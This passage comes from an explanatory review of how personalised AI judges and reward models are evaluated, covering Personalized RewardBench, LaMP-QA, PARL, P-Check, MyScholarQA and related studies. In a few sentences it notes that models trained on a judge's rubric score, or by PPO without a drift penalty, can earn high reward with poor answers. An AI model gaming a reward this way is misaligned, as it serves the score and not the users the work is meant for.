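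Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with P-GenRM's scores. This raised its average mark for personal fit from 2.95 to 3.35 out of 5, as judged by three graders that were given the user's past preferences. Qwen2.5-72B, a model nine times as large, got 3.21. P-GenRM wasn't one of the graders, so the evaluation isn't circular. OpenAI made both o3 and one of the graders, and a judge may favour its own model family even when it uses a rubric, but the graders from Anthropic and Google also preferred the trained model to the larger ones. However, all three graders were judging what would suit someone else. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model with an ordinary reward model, so the higher marks may partly reflect answers that would please anyone.

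Seo and Lee had Llama 3 8B write ten answers to each BESPOKE question and used P-Check to select the best. The benchmark's evaluator, whose underlying model they don't name, scored the selected answers 59.8 on average, compared with 51.6 without selection. Overlap with human-annotated reference answers also rose from 7.9 to 9.4 on one standard measure, which is crude but doesn't depend on a language model's judgement.

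### Three requirements of a personal rubric

Accuracy tests check whether a rubric leads to the right verdict. In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set three requirements for the rubric itself. It should be representative, capturing the main preferences in the person's history. It should be consistent, with criteria that hold across that history and not just in one text. And it should be discriminative, separating the person's own writing from good but generic text by a model.

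Their method, PARL, reads up to ten of a person's reviews, posts or headlines and proposes criteria such as a casual tone with frequent contractions. It discards any criterion that some of those texts fail. Reinforcement learning then rewards the generator when the person's next text meets the remaining criteria better than five model-written imitations do. The central part of the reward multiplies one term for each imitation:

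sigmoid(20 × (score of the person's text − score of the imitation))

Scores run from 0 to 1. If the person's text scores 0.1 higher than every imitation, each term is 0.88 and the product of the five terms is 0.53. A single convincing imitation lowers the product.

Experiments by Qiu and colleagues show that a rubric needs to do more than fit the person, because criteria can describe someone accurately without containing anything learned about them. When the generator was rewarded only for criteria that the person's text met, Amazon reviewers' own texts met all their criteria every time, but so did nearly all the imitations. When PARL was given no history, the reviewers' texts met the criteria 95.3% of the time, slightly more often than with the full history, and the best imitation met them even more often.

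With the full method, reviewers' texts met every criterion 93.1% of the time. The figure was 27.2% for a model that knew nothing about the reviewer, but 90.5% for the best imitation. Qwen3 models wrote the imitations, wrote the rubrics and did the grading, so the rubrics may partly distinguish human writing from Qwen3's rather than one person's writing from another's. Spelling mistakes, for example, would distinguish most people from a language model. The tests also treat whatever the person wrote as the correct answer, but people don't necessarily want answers in their own writing style. Ben may write hurried, unpunctuated messages and still want a carefully formatted repayment schedule.

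### Criteria that only look well founded

A user who reads the Guns N' Roses checklist can object that it has no item on factual accuracy. Seo and Lee's own experiments suggest that it is harder to spot a criterion that sounds convincing but is wrong.

Seo and Lee had GPT-4o write two opposing checklists for the same question for each of 100 PRISM users, one justifying the answer the user chose and the other justifying the answer the user rejected. Human checkers made sure both were plausibly grounded in the user's history, correcting or replacing any that weren't. Seo and Lee then gave four language models the history and the question and asked which checklist explained the user's choice. The models did little better than chance. But judges given the correct checklist predicted the user's choices between other answers far more accurately. A checklist evidently influences the verdict strongly,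 so a plausible but wrong one could make a judge much less accurate.

The evidence that P-Check cites for each criterion offers limited protection. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the training checklists, it had seen which answer the user preferred, but it was told to hide this and write each criterion as if it came only from the summary and the question. This instruction was practical, because the generator won't see the answers when it writes new checklists. But as a result, the generator learned from examples whose stated evidence was not the whole reason for the criterion.

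Seo and Lee also report a case where P-Check went wrong. A user whose history favoured direct, factual answers asked whether animals go to heaven or hell. The user preferred a warm, personal reply saying that animals go to a happy place. P-Check's two essential criteria instead required the reply to state that there is no scientific consensus and explain the lack of evidence. The preferred reply scored 8.5, while a neutral one that declined to take a view scored 20.1. These criteria were based on the user's liking for factual information, much the same evidence that supported the successful checklist about Guns N' Roses.

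PARL's consistency test probably wouldn't have caught this error, because the user may well have liked facts throughout the history. The mistake was to apply that preference to a question of faith. A strict consistency test could make such mistakes more likely, because it keeps only the preferences that never vary. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), which builds personal rubrics for judging role-play conversations, addresses this by attaching conditions and counterexamples to each rule to specify when it applies. It also bars the judge from using an answer's length as a substitute for the user's experience.

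Nobody in these studies asked the users whether the criteria were right. Seo and Lee had GPT-5 grade the checklists, and P-Check's scored 3.81, against 3.54 for GPT-4o-mini's. But GPT-5 compared them with checklists that GPT-4o had written after seeing the user's choice, so the grade measures agreement with GPT-4o's explanation of that choice. A better test would be to show users the criteria for their own questions, mixed with plausible false ones, and ask which they recognise. This would still miss some preferences because, as Seo and Lee acknowledge, people can't always say what they like about an answer's tone or pacing.

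## Testing judges on pairs that differ in personal fit: Personalized RewardBench

Personalized RewardBench, which Ma and colleagues released in April 2026, tests judges against criteria taken from posts on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. People who post there usually describe their situation and what they need to know, so they state what they want before anyone answers. The benchmark has 2,830 questions, each with a personal rubric and two answers, one written to meet the rubric and one written not to meet it. A judge is right when it prefers the answer that meets the rubric.

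### Rubrics from the asker's own post

The questions and rubrics come from an earlier benchmark, *LaMP-QA* (Salemi and Zamani, 2025), which used the title of each StackExchange post as the question and hid the description from the systems answering it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro removed factual questions that have the same answer for everyone, along with posts that didn't say what an answer should cover. It then extracted the points that the asker wanted covered from each remaining description, about five per question. The asker's profile consists of their earlier posts, more than 100 per person on average.

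Two annotators compared each of 100 rubrics with the original description and gave them an average of 4.9 out of 5. The scale measured only how many of the asker's needs the rubric included, so a rubric with a few invented criteria could still get full marks. Salemi and Zamani also acknowledge that askers may leave out things they want.

These rubrics are closer to a first-person judgement than P-Check's, which a model infers from a user's past choices. But they mostly record what someone needed from one answer, which may have little to do with their lasting tastes. Suppose Ben's post about mortgages mentions two offers from his bank and asks which is cheaper. His rubric would include a comparison of the two offers, and no judge could infer that from his earlier posts, even if it had learned from them that he likes formulas.

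### Two answers to each question

Gemini-3-Flash, a newer Google model, wrote both answers to each question, each in at most 100 words. Both prompts included the question, the user's past posts and the rubric. One prompt presented the rubric as a list of things the user expects, while the other presented it as a list of things the user doesn't expect and the answer should avoid.

Annotators rated both answers in all 2,830 pairs against the rubrics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers written to meet the rubric averaged 0.97 and the rejected answers 0.12. Annotators also rated both sets well on general quality, but the rejected answers scored lower on relevance and helpfulness, so the pairs differ in more than personal fit.

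In one pair, for example, a PhD student bored with their research asks whether to tell their supervisor. The rubric includes communication with the supervisor, a comparison of the proposed methods and the effect on productivity. The preferred answer suggests talking openly with the supervisor and proposing a new direction. The rejected answer recommends changing the research and never mentions the supervisor.

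Ma and colleagues present this pair, the first in its subject area, as an example of personal criteria overlapping with generally good advice. The rejected answer also fails to answer the question, so a judge that knew nothing about the student could easily choose correctly. This is probably common in the benchmark, because the points an asker most wants covered are often points that any helpful answer would cover.

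### Accuracy without the profile

In the main test, the judges saw the question and the two answers but not the user's profile. The most accurate judge, Gemini-3-Flash, chose correctly 75.94% of the time. Without the profile, a judge can beat chance only by using general standards of quality or whatever the question and answers reveal about the user. The answers sometimes mention the user's history, but the accuracy figure still mainly measures how often general standards of quality agree with a personal rubric.

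Ma and colleagues also trained five kinds of reward model on Chatbot Arena comparisons: an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, SynthesizeMe, and three earlier personalised methods (GPO, VPL and PAL). The table gives each model's accuracy averaged over the benchmark's three subject areas, which are arts and entertainment, lifestyle and personal development, and society and culture.

| Method | 3B, no profile | 3B, with profile | 8B, no profile | 8B, with profile |
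|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |

Four publicly available general reward models scored 67% to 71%, and none of the eight-billion-parameter models reached that range. At three billion parameters, the Bradley–Terry model did better than all four personalised methods, with or without the profile. Adding the profile helped most of the larger models but reduced the accuracy of three of the five smaller ones. The paper is inconsistent about how much user information some of the "no profile" versions still received.

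The personalised methods scored low partly because they normally learn from a user's past choices, which the benchmark doesn't include. PAL, for example, usually learns separate weights for each user, so Ma and colleagues had to use a small network to predict the weights from the user's five most recent posts.

### What happens when the judge sees the profile

As described earlier, general reward models became less accurate when they were given the raw profile, but recovered when Ma and colleagues' planner turned it into a rubric. A full profile of more than 100 posts may run to well over 10,000 words, mostly about other problems, so a judge has to find the relevant parts.

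Ma and colleagues based the planner on a design by Salemi and Zamani and trained it on LaMP-QA's separate training questions, for which the true rubrics are known. The planner learned to predict the rubric word by word from the question and profile. Accuracy recovered for every family of reward models.

Salemi and Zamani had found a similar pattern in models that write answers. They gave three models up to ten relevant posts from a profile, and had a judge score the answers from 0 to 1 against the true rubrics:

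| Model writing the answers | No profile | Another user's profile | Asker's profile | Asker's profile and planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 0.281 | 0.400 | 0.457 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.416 | 0.347 | 0.428 | 0.453 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.468 | 0.374 | 0.471 | 0.534 |

The asker's own posts made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy until the planner turned them into a list of points. Scores rose as the planner received more of these posts, so some of its benefit came from them. The rest may have come from its training on about 24,000 rubrics, which would teach it what askers in general want. Ma and colleagues didn't test their judges with a planner that had no posts, or had somebody else's, so it is unclear how much of the recovered accuracy depended on the individual asker.

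Other studies suggest that the form of the profile matters. Zhang and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the stated preferences of PRISM users, or had it infer a persona before judging, and its accuracy rose consistently. Demographics are less useful. In tests by Ryan and colleagues, also on PRISM, they raised the smallest Llama judge's accuracy from 51.7% to 55.0% but lowered the largest judge's from 54.4% to 53.9%. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), a small Qwen3 judge with a written persona ranked 49.9% of pairs correctly on a personalised writing task, no better than guessing.

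When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini-3-Flash the true rubric along with the profile, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%, depending on the subject area. This was more than 20 points above the best ordinary result, a gap they attribute to judges failing to infer personal preferences. However, the writer had been given the same rubric as instructions for how the two answers should differ, so a near-perfect score mainly confirms that the writer followed them. Part of the gap may also be impossible to close from a profile, as with Ben's two mortgage offers.

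### Shortcuts and favouritism

A judge might also tell the answers apart by style. To check this, Ma and colleagues trained a simple classifier only on how often each answer used 150 function words, such as "the" and "of". It identified the preferred answers with 61% to 65% accuracy. They reasonably conclude that style alone doesn't reliably separate the two sets. But the classifier, which had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own answers, still did better on average than three of the five larger reward models did without a profile. An accuracy in the low 60s is therefore weak evidence that a judge is choosing answers by how well they meet the user's needs.

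The preferred answers also shared 1.6 to 1.8 times as much of their wording with the rubric as the rejected ones. A judge given the true rubric could therefore get many pairs right by matching words. To test whether judges depended on exact phrasing, Ma and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B reword every answer. The accuracy of six general reward models that hadn't seen the rubric changed by at most 2.1 points, so they were probably responding to content.

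Gemini-3-Flash was the most accurate judge, and it also wrote both answers in every pair. Because it wrote both, some of its possible bias toward its own writing cancels out. If it added one point to everything it had written, scores of 7 and 6 would become 8 and 7, and the verdict would stay the same. A general bias toward Google's models would cancel out in the same way.

Favouritism doesn't cancel if it is stronger for one of the two answers. Gemini wrote the rejected answers with instructions to leave out points that it would probably have included otherwise. If it favours answers like the ones it would normally write, it will favour the preferred answers for a reason unrelated to the user. Gemini may also misinterpret a question in the same way when writing and when judging. The rewording test doesn't address either problem, because Ma and colleagues report it only for the six general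 reward models. A second set of answers, written by another developer's model, would show whether Gemini keeps its lead. According to an appendix, Qwen2.5-32B was used for "benchmark generation". If that model wrote some of the answers, Qwen judges would raise the same concern.

### Whether the benchmark predicts better answers

Researchers want to use a benchmark to choose a reward model without trying each one, so Ma and colleagues tested whether the reward models that scored well on Personalized RewardBench were also better at guiding another model's answers. They used six general reward models, three from the Skywork family and three from InternLM2. In best-of-16 selection, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, wrote 16 candidate answers and the reward model picked the best. In a separate experiment, each reward model supplied the rewards for training the same model with PPO, a standard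 reinforcement learning algorithm. Qwen2.5-32B then graded the answers against the true rubrics, giving 0, 1 or 2 for each criterion. The table shows these scores on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Reward model | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 71.0% (1st) | 0.2261 (1st) | 0.3332 (1st) |
| Skywork 8B | 68.6% (2nd) | 0.1871 (5th) | 0.1419 (4th) |
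| Skywork 1B | 67.1% (3rd) | 0.1904 (3rd) | 0.1653 (3rd) |
| Skywork 3B | 67.0% (4th) | 0.1895 (4th) | 0.0933 (5th) |
| InternLM2 20B | 66.1% (5th) | 0.1793 (6th) | 0.0768 (6th) |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.5% (6th) | 0.2193 (2nd) | 0.3287 (2nd) |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship. For n models, with d as the difference between a model's two ranks, it is:

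ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

For best-of-16, the squared differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/210 = 0.26. For PPO, they add up to 22, so ρ = 0.37. The smallest InternLM2 model accounts for 16 of each total because it ranked last on the benchmark but second at steering.

Six reward models are too few to support Ma and colleagues' claim that accuracy on their benchmark is a "faithful predictor" of how a reward model will steer another model. Even if accuracy and steering were unrelated, six models would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient R_s*, a correlation over six items has to reach 0.886 to be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. A correlation of 0.37 would need 29 reward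 models to be significant at that level, and one of 0.26 would need 59.

Ma and colleagues respond that the rankings are robust because each accuracy rests on roughly 1,000 pairs per subject area. But more pairs only make each reward model's own score more precise. The claim is about reward models in general, so each model counts as a single observation, however many pairs it has judged. The accuracies also aren't entirely settled, because the rewording test lists figures for the same six models on the original answers that differ from these by as much as 6.6 points. With those figures, the best-of-16 correlation would be 0.43.

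Personalized RewardBench also reports NDCG scores for the benchmark of 0.92 for best-of-16 and 0.93 for PPO. NDCG gives most of its weight to the top of the ranking. With six models and the paper's formula, a benchmark that puts the right model first scores at least 0.90, even if it ranks the other five in reverse order. A random ranking would put the right model first one time in six.

Personalized RewardBench did better on all of these measures than the contentious Chatbot Arena and PRISM pairs that Ryan and colleagues selected. But it had an advantage, because the steered models answered its own questions and Qwen2.5-32B graded their answers against its own rubrics. The test would have been fairer if real users had chosen between the steered answers.

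Other studies have run this kind of check on many more reward models. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) used 20 for best-of-16 selection. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of general quality, used 113 and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark scores and best-of-16 results, though it used a different measure of correlation. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also trained models by PPO with 17 reward models. High benchmark scores often did not lead to good PPO results when the reward model and the model being trained came from different base models. All six of Ma and colleagues' reward models have a different base from the Qwen model they trained.

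The PPO results may also reflect the training setup more than how well the reward models judge personal fit. Ma and colleagues turned off the usual penalty for drifting too far from the original model, which makes it easier to earn high rewards with bad answers. The model averaged 0.136 on the rubrics before PPO, and training with two of the six reward models lowered that average. With InternLM2 20B, its score fell below 0.01 in two of the three subject areas.

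### The judge behind the steering results

Every score in the steering test depends on Qwen2.5-32B, which graded answers from a much smaller model in its own family. Any preference for its own family probably had little effect on the ranking, since all the answers came from versions of the same small model.

The judge's ability to tell similar answers apart is a bigger concern. Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the annotators about which answer better met the rubric in 97.5% of the benchmark's pairs. But those pairs were designed to differ sharply, and the judge still gave the rejected answers an average of 0.39, compared with the annotators' 0.12. The steered answers were much closer together. In best-of-16 selection, less than 0.001 separated the third and fourth reward models.

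Salemi and Zamani tested the same judge on 100 pairs in which both answers were genuine attempts to help the user. When it scored each criterion separately, it agreed with annotators 73% of the time. When it gave each answer a single overall score, agreement fell to 58%. When it compared two answers directly, reversing their order changed its choice in 78% of cases. The 73% figure is the better guide to its performance in comparing real systems. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in training. As a model improves, its candidate answers all satisfy the broad criteria, and a rubric written in advance can easily miss the remaining differences.

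Researchers still use LaMP-QA, including in *Rubric-Aware On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Personalization* (2026). *Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) uses Qwen2.5-32B's rubric score as the main training reward. A model trained this way could learn to write answers that barely meet the rubric, because the judge gives them credit.

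## Predicting a person's verdict from a profile: a 2024 test and the MyScholarQA interviews

The rubrics in Personalized RewardBench record what people wanted before they saw any answers. A more direct check is to have a person choose between two answers, give a judge only that person's profile, and see whether the judge predicts the choice. Dong and colleagues ran such a test in 2024. Their models are now old, but they also gave part of the task to human strangers, which helps show how much anyone can infer from a profile. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026) interviewed users of a personalised research assistant that had already done well with model judges, then tested whether such judges could predict the users' complaints.

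### Four tests with very different scores

Dong and colleagues tested four language models as judges. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest average accuracy. Every case had two options, so random guessing would be right half the time.

| Data | What the judge had to predict | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which of two chatbot answers the person rated higher | 72.8% |
| OpinionQA | Which of two survey answers the person gave | 63.5% |
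| Empathy data | Which of two reactions to a news article the person wrote | 59.1% |
| Reddit profiles | Which of two replies the person wrote | 94.6% |

The person's own rating, survey answer or writing determines the correct option. Only PRISM resembles the job of grading personalised answers. Dong and colleagues removed PRISM answers written by the judge's own model, so self-preference couldn't affect the result. They also removed refusals and pairs that the person had rated within 10 points of each other, which makes the test easier than judging every pair.

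The Reddit score is so high because the replies contain clues about who wrote them. The dataset is designed to test whether models can infer personal details from what people write. For example, someone who remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school is probably 45 to 50. No two people in the data had answered the same question, so Dong and colleagues paired each person's reply with one that someone with a similar profile gave to a different question. If the profile mentions outdoor activities, and one reply is about hiking and the other about watching films at home, the judge only has to match the text to the description. Nobody had expressed a preference between the replies. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this task may not be real personalisation, but they include its score in GPT-4's average of 72.5%, which would be 65.1% without it.

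### When the profile doesn't bear on the question

Dong and colleagues attribute much of the error to persona sparsity, the lack of relevant information in a profile. Longer profiles help only partly, because it is hard to know in advance which facts will matter, and people often don't finish long questionnaires.

The profiles in this test were mostly demographics, such as age, education and religion. Without a profile, accuracy was 68.5% on PRISM, 57.5% on OpinionQA and 49.8% on the empathy data. The table's caption attributes these figures to Command R+, a Cohere model, but the matching figures with a profile are GPT-4's. GPT-4 therefore achieved about four-fifths of its advantage over guessing on PRISM without knowing anything about the person. In an earlier version of the paper, Dong and colleagues note that the two PRISM answers often differ so much in quality that the preferred one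 is obvious whatever the profile.

For OpinionQA, 50% is too low a baseline. If 65% of respondents give the same answer to a survey question, a judge that always predicts that answer will be right 65% of the time. Dong and colleagues used 15 questions with 200 respondents each, but they don't report the accuracy of this strategy, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's 63.5% beats it.

A profile with very little information may even be worse than none. When the profile gave only a PRISM user's location, ethnicity or education, GPT-4's accuracy was between 59% and 61%, compared with 68.5% without a profile. The comparison isn't exact, because these single-fact tests cover somewhat fewer pairs. The choice of fact may also matter, since the counts in Dong and colleagues' earlier version work out at 72.7% when the profile gave only the user's religion. But the low scores suggest that a judge told to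 use a profile will sometimes use it even when it is irrelevant, and give less weight to which answer is better.

### Answering only when certain

To deal with persona sparsity, Dong and colleagues had the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100 along with each verdict. They told it to give scores above 80 only when the profile decisively supports the prediction, and they used 80 as the threshold for a high-certainty verdict. The percentages below come from the paper's raw counts.

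| Judge and data | Share of cases with high certainty | Accuracy on those cases | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PRISM | 12.1% | 90.0% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4, OpinionQA | 15.9% | 80.2% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4, empathy data | 0.8% | 100% (4 cases) | 58.8% |
| Llama 3 70B, OpinionQA | 45.4% | 70.6% | 56.6% |
| Command R+, OpinionQA | 0.1% | 100% (2 cases) | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5, OpinionQA | 96.6% | 56.8% | 56.9% |

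On PRISM, GPT-4 judged 991 pairs and got 720 right and 271 wrong. If it had answered only when certain, it would have given 120 verdicts, 108 of them right and 12 wrong. That would have avoided 259 errors, but it would also have lost 612 correct verdicts and left 871 pairs without a verdict. At that rate, a researcher who wanted 500 high-certainty verdicts would need about 4,100 pairs. The 90% accuracy of the 120 verdicts is also fairly imprecise, because with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be between 83% and 94%.

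The certainty scores aren't comparable between models. The same threshold accepts nearly all of GPT-3.5's verdicts on OpinionQA and almost none of Command R+'s. GPT-3.5's certainty also doesn't predict whether its verdicts are right. Anyone using this method would have to use some first-person verdicts to choose a separate threshold for each judge.

The remaining cases are also not a random sample. Dong and colleagues recommend giving priority to high-certainty cases when comparing methods of personalisation. This is reasonable on OpinionQA, where certainty depended on how much information the judge had about the person. The number of high-certainty cases fell from 480 with the full profile to 239 with three facts, and to 26 or fewer with one. On PRISM, however, GPT-4 gave high certainty for 115 pairs with three facts and 120 with all nine. With only the user's location, ethnicity or education,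 it gave high certainty for none. But in the earlier version, it did so for 92 pairs with only the user's religion, which Dong and colleagues considered less important. Many of the high-certainty pairs may therefore have had one answer that almost anyone would prefer. For example, a judge can be very sure that Ben prefers a correct repayment formula to a wrong one. If most of the high-certainty pairs are like this, the comparison will favour the system with better answers in general and leave out the difficult questions of taste.

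### Strangers with the same profiles

Researchers often check a personalised judge against paid annotators who read the same profile. To find out how accurate such annotators are, Dong and colleagues recruited 30 Americans through Prolific, a website for research participants. For each of 300 OpinionQA cases, three of them predicted the survey answer, and the majority's prediction counted as the human verdict.

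The annotators were right in 190 cases (63.3%) and GPT-4 in 187 (62.3%), a difference far too small to matter. Single annotators did slightly worse, at 59.6%. Dong and colleagues also report that GPT-4 did better than people on high-certainty cases, getting 38 of 48 right against their 30 of 42. With so few cases, that gap could easily be chance, and the two sets of cases aren't the same.

This is a good argument for replacing paid annotators with a model when the task is to guess a stranger's opinion from demographics, but it gives little reason to trust either. The annotators were wrong more than a third of the time, and any two of them agreed only about 60% of the time. A judge that matched them perfectly would make all the same mistakes. A newer model might infer more from the same ten facts than GPT-4 did, but persona sparsity limits any person or model working from a profile.

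### A research assistant that did well with model judges

Balepur and colleagues built MyScholarQA, a tool with much richer profiles. It is a "deep research" system, which answers a scientific question by finding papers and combining them into a long report with citations. It first reads papers that the user has picked and infers a profile of 25 statements about what the user knows, how they work and write, what they believe and whom they write for. When the user asks a question, it proposes actions, such as adding a section on metrics or skipping basic definitions, and then writes a report that follows the actions the user approves. Users can edit both the profile and the actions.

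In the first evaluation, sets of papers by computer scientists each stood in for a real user. Balepur and colleagues combined these sets with research questions from an existing benchmark to make 291 test cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged most of the output, chose the personalised actions over generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote them. MyScholarQA's reports also beat those of five other systems on three of five measures, though OpenAI's system wrote only ten reports because it was expensive and slow.

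The team had also checked the judge. One researcher graded 30 to 50 examples for each new measure, and the team revised the judge's instructions until its grades mostly matched the researcher's. Final agreement on the yes-or-no measures was between 82% and 97%. But the researcher was not the user, so these figures again measure agreement between two third-person judgements.

In an earlier pilot study, by contrast, five users of an early version liked personalised and generic actions about equally, at around 60%. The judge assessed which actions suited the profile, and actions written from the profile naturally did, whereas the users were deciding whether they wanted the actions at all. All five still preferred the personalised reports to generic ones.

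### What 21 researchers disliked

Balepur and colleagues then recruited 21 computer science researchers who regularly used deep research tools. Each brought five papers and three questions to a 90-minute interview and thought aloud while reviewing the profile, the proposed actions and the reports. They made 1,044 judgements and were satisfied with 73% of the outputs.

One of the researchers sorted the complaints into 20 kinds of flaw, and a second checked 60 of the labels and agreed with 90% of them. These are the nine most common:

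| Output | Flaw | Share of flaws in that output |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Applies something true of a few papers to the user in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast, such as "you are X, not Y" | 12.2% |
| Action | Is so specific that the report would leave out too much | 43.8% |
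| Action | Strays from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Uses a format or style the user didn't want | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of the requested action | 22.8% |

Balepur and colleagues describe all nine flaws as invisible to their earlier measures. Most of them were not covered by any measure, but two overlap with things the judge had measured. Its results showed that personalised actions conflicted with the question more often than generic ones did, and that MyScholarQA's reports followed only an estimated 83% of the actions. These results gave some warning of the two problems, but not of how much they would matter to users.

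Some of the less common complaints would be very hard to detect without the user. Several profile statements were accurate but described parts of the papers that the user didn't care about. This is a form of persona sparsity that more reading wouldn't fix, because the papers don't show which parts their reader values. Users also rejected some actions because they doubted that the tool could carry them out.

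First-person verdicts also have weaknesses. A user knows whether a report is what they wanted, but may not know what it missed. For example, MyScholarQA highlights the passages that respond to each action, and when it highlighted nothing, some users assumed that no relevant material existed, although the system may have failed.

### Whether judges could have predicted the complaints

The earlier judge hadn't checked for most of these flaws, so Balepur and colleagues tested whether a judge could find them when told what to look for. They gave four language models a description of the flaw, six examples and the context the user had seen. The models predicted whether the user had been satisfied with a particular output.

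For each flaw, the test matched every output a user disliked with two that the same user liked. One was chosen at random, and the other, called a hard negative, was the liked output most similar in style to the disliked one. Users therefore liked two-thirds of the outputs in the test, so a judge that always predicted "satisfied" would be right about 67% of the time. None of the four judges did significantly better than that on any of the nine flaws.

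Taking all the outputs from the same user is sensible, because a judge can't score well just by learning which users complain a lot. The hard negatives also stop it from relying on writing style, but they make the test harder than ordinary use, where good and bad outputs may differ in more obvious ways. The result therefore doesn't measure how often a judge would be right about a typical MyScholarQA output.

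The samples are also small. The percentages in the full list of flaws imply that each of the nine flaws was tested on 18 to 43 disliked outputs, or roughly 54 to 129 cases with the liked ones included. With 54 cases, a judge would need 43 right, or 80%, to beat a 67% guess at the usual 5% significance level. Balepur and colleagues also corrected for multiple comparisons. If the correction covers all 36 combinations of judge and flaw, the judge would need 47 right, or 87%, and even with 129 cases it would need about 80%. A judge with a true accuracy of 75% would be useful but would usually fail this test.

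Accuracy can also understate how useful a judge is. Suppose a judge catches 70% of the disliked outputs and correctly passes 65% of the liked ones. Because there are twice as many liked outputs, its accuracy is (0.70 + 2 × 0.65) / 3 = 67%, the same as always predicting "satisfied". Yet this judge could help a developer find problems, which the constant guess never would. Reporting the rates for liked and disliked outputs separately would show which kind of failure this was.

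The small samples don't fully explain the judges' poor results. Balepur and colleagues repeated the test with fewer examples, and again without the descriptions of the flaws, and the judges still did worse than the constant guess. If the judges had been good at the task and merely short of data, at least some of them should have come out clearly ahead. They seem not to have been good at predicting the complaints, though the results don't show that they had no ability at all. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that another prompt, or a reward model trained on many more users' verdicts, might do better.

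No human strangers attempted the task, and Dong and colleagues' results suggest that they might have struggled too. The users did not rate the same outputs twice, so nobody knows how well their first verdicts would have predicted their second. All the users were computer scientists trying a single tool.

Despite these limits, the interviews provide evidence that few personalisation studies collect. Balepur and colleagues surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a major conference on language technology. Only two included a study in which real users assessed outputs personalised for them. Eighteen used model judges, and only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable.

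### Evidence in the judges' favour

A judge may do better when it can learn from a person's past choices. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SenseJudge*, start from ten choices that a person made in one category of question, such as maths or translation. For each choice, the language model DeepSeek-R1 writes a short statement of the preference that might explain it. The method then tries every combination of the ten statements and keeps the combination that best reproduces the ten choices. To judge a new pair of answers, a model applies each statement in that combination separately and takes a majority vote.

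The selection step is useful because a single choice can have many explanations. In Li and colleagues' maths example, some of the ten statements describe someone who likes long, exhaustive checking, and others describe someone who finds it redundant. The method kept two, both describing a preference for clear, economical reasoning.

Four language models of different sizes were right 60.3% to 66.9% of the time without the statements and 67.9% to 72.8% with them. The gains ranged from 5.9 to 8.8 points. None of the general reward models in the comparison reached 65%.

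The judge had to predict the annotators' own preferences. Three annotators each chose between the same 1,000 pairs of answers. But other people had asked the questions, through an online chatbot service, and the annotators didn't need the answers. An annotator choosing between two translations may care about different things from the person who needs one.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from capturing individual taste. All three annotators chose the same answer in 49% of cases, and in the rest, two agreed against one. A judge that always sided with the majority would therefore match an annotator's choice 83% of the time on average, ten points above SenseJudge's best result. SenseJudge's statements could have raised accuracy just by describing what the three annotators had in common. This could be tested by judging one annotator's pairs with another's statements, much like replacing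 Ana's profile with Ben's. If accuracy stayed the same, the statements would not be capturing individual taste.

Agreement was higher in a study of conversation, *Teaching Language Models to Evolve with Users* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025). They trained a small language model to work out a user's profile while chatting and to adapt its replies. GPT-4o-mini played the user and also scored each reply, giving credit only if it was natural, relevant, logical, engaging and informative. Human annotators later graded 300 replies from the training records and agreed with the judge on 261 (87%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74.

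This is well above the 72.8% that GPT-4 reached on all the PRISM pairs, but the task was easier. The annotators used the same checklist as the judge and read the same profile, which the model in training had inferred about a simulated user. Their agreement is good evidence that the judge applies the checklist much as people do, but it can't show whether the user would have liked the reply, because the user wasn't a real person.

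## When a reward model grades the system it steered: Pref-LaMP

If a judge predicts a choice someone has already made, researchers can check it against that choice. A reward model that steers what a language model writes is harder to check because, as *LoRe* points out, the people behind an existing dataset aren't available to rate the new answers. The quickest substitute is to have the same reward model grade them, but that makes the evaluation circular. Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, a benchmark that avoids this by comparing each output with something the user wrote. They conclude that a reward model's ranking accuracy doesn't predict the quality of the text it helps to produce. Ma and colleagues concluded the opposite from Personalized RewardBench.

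### How circular evaluation works

Suppose a reward model has learned from Ben's past choices that he likes formulas. A language model writes 16 drafts about mortgages, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. A researcher then uses the same reward model to judge this pick against an ordinary draft from the same language model.

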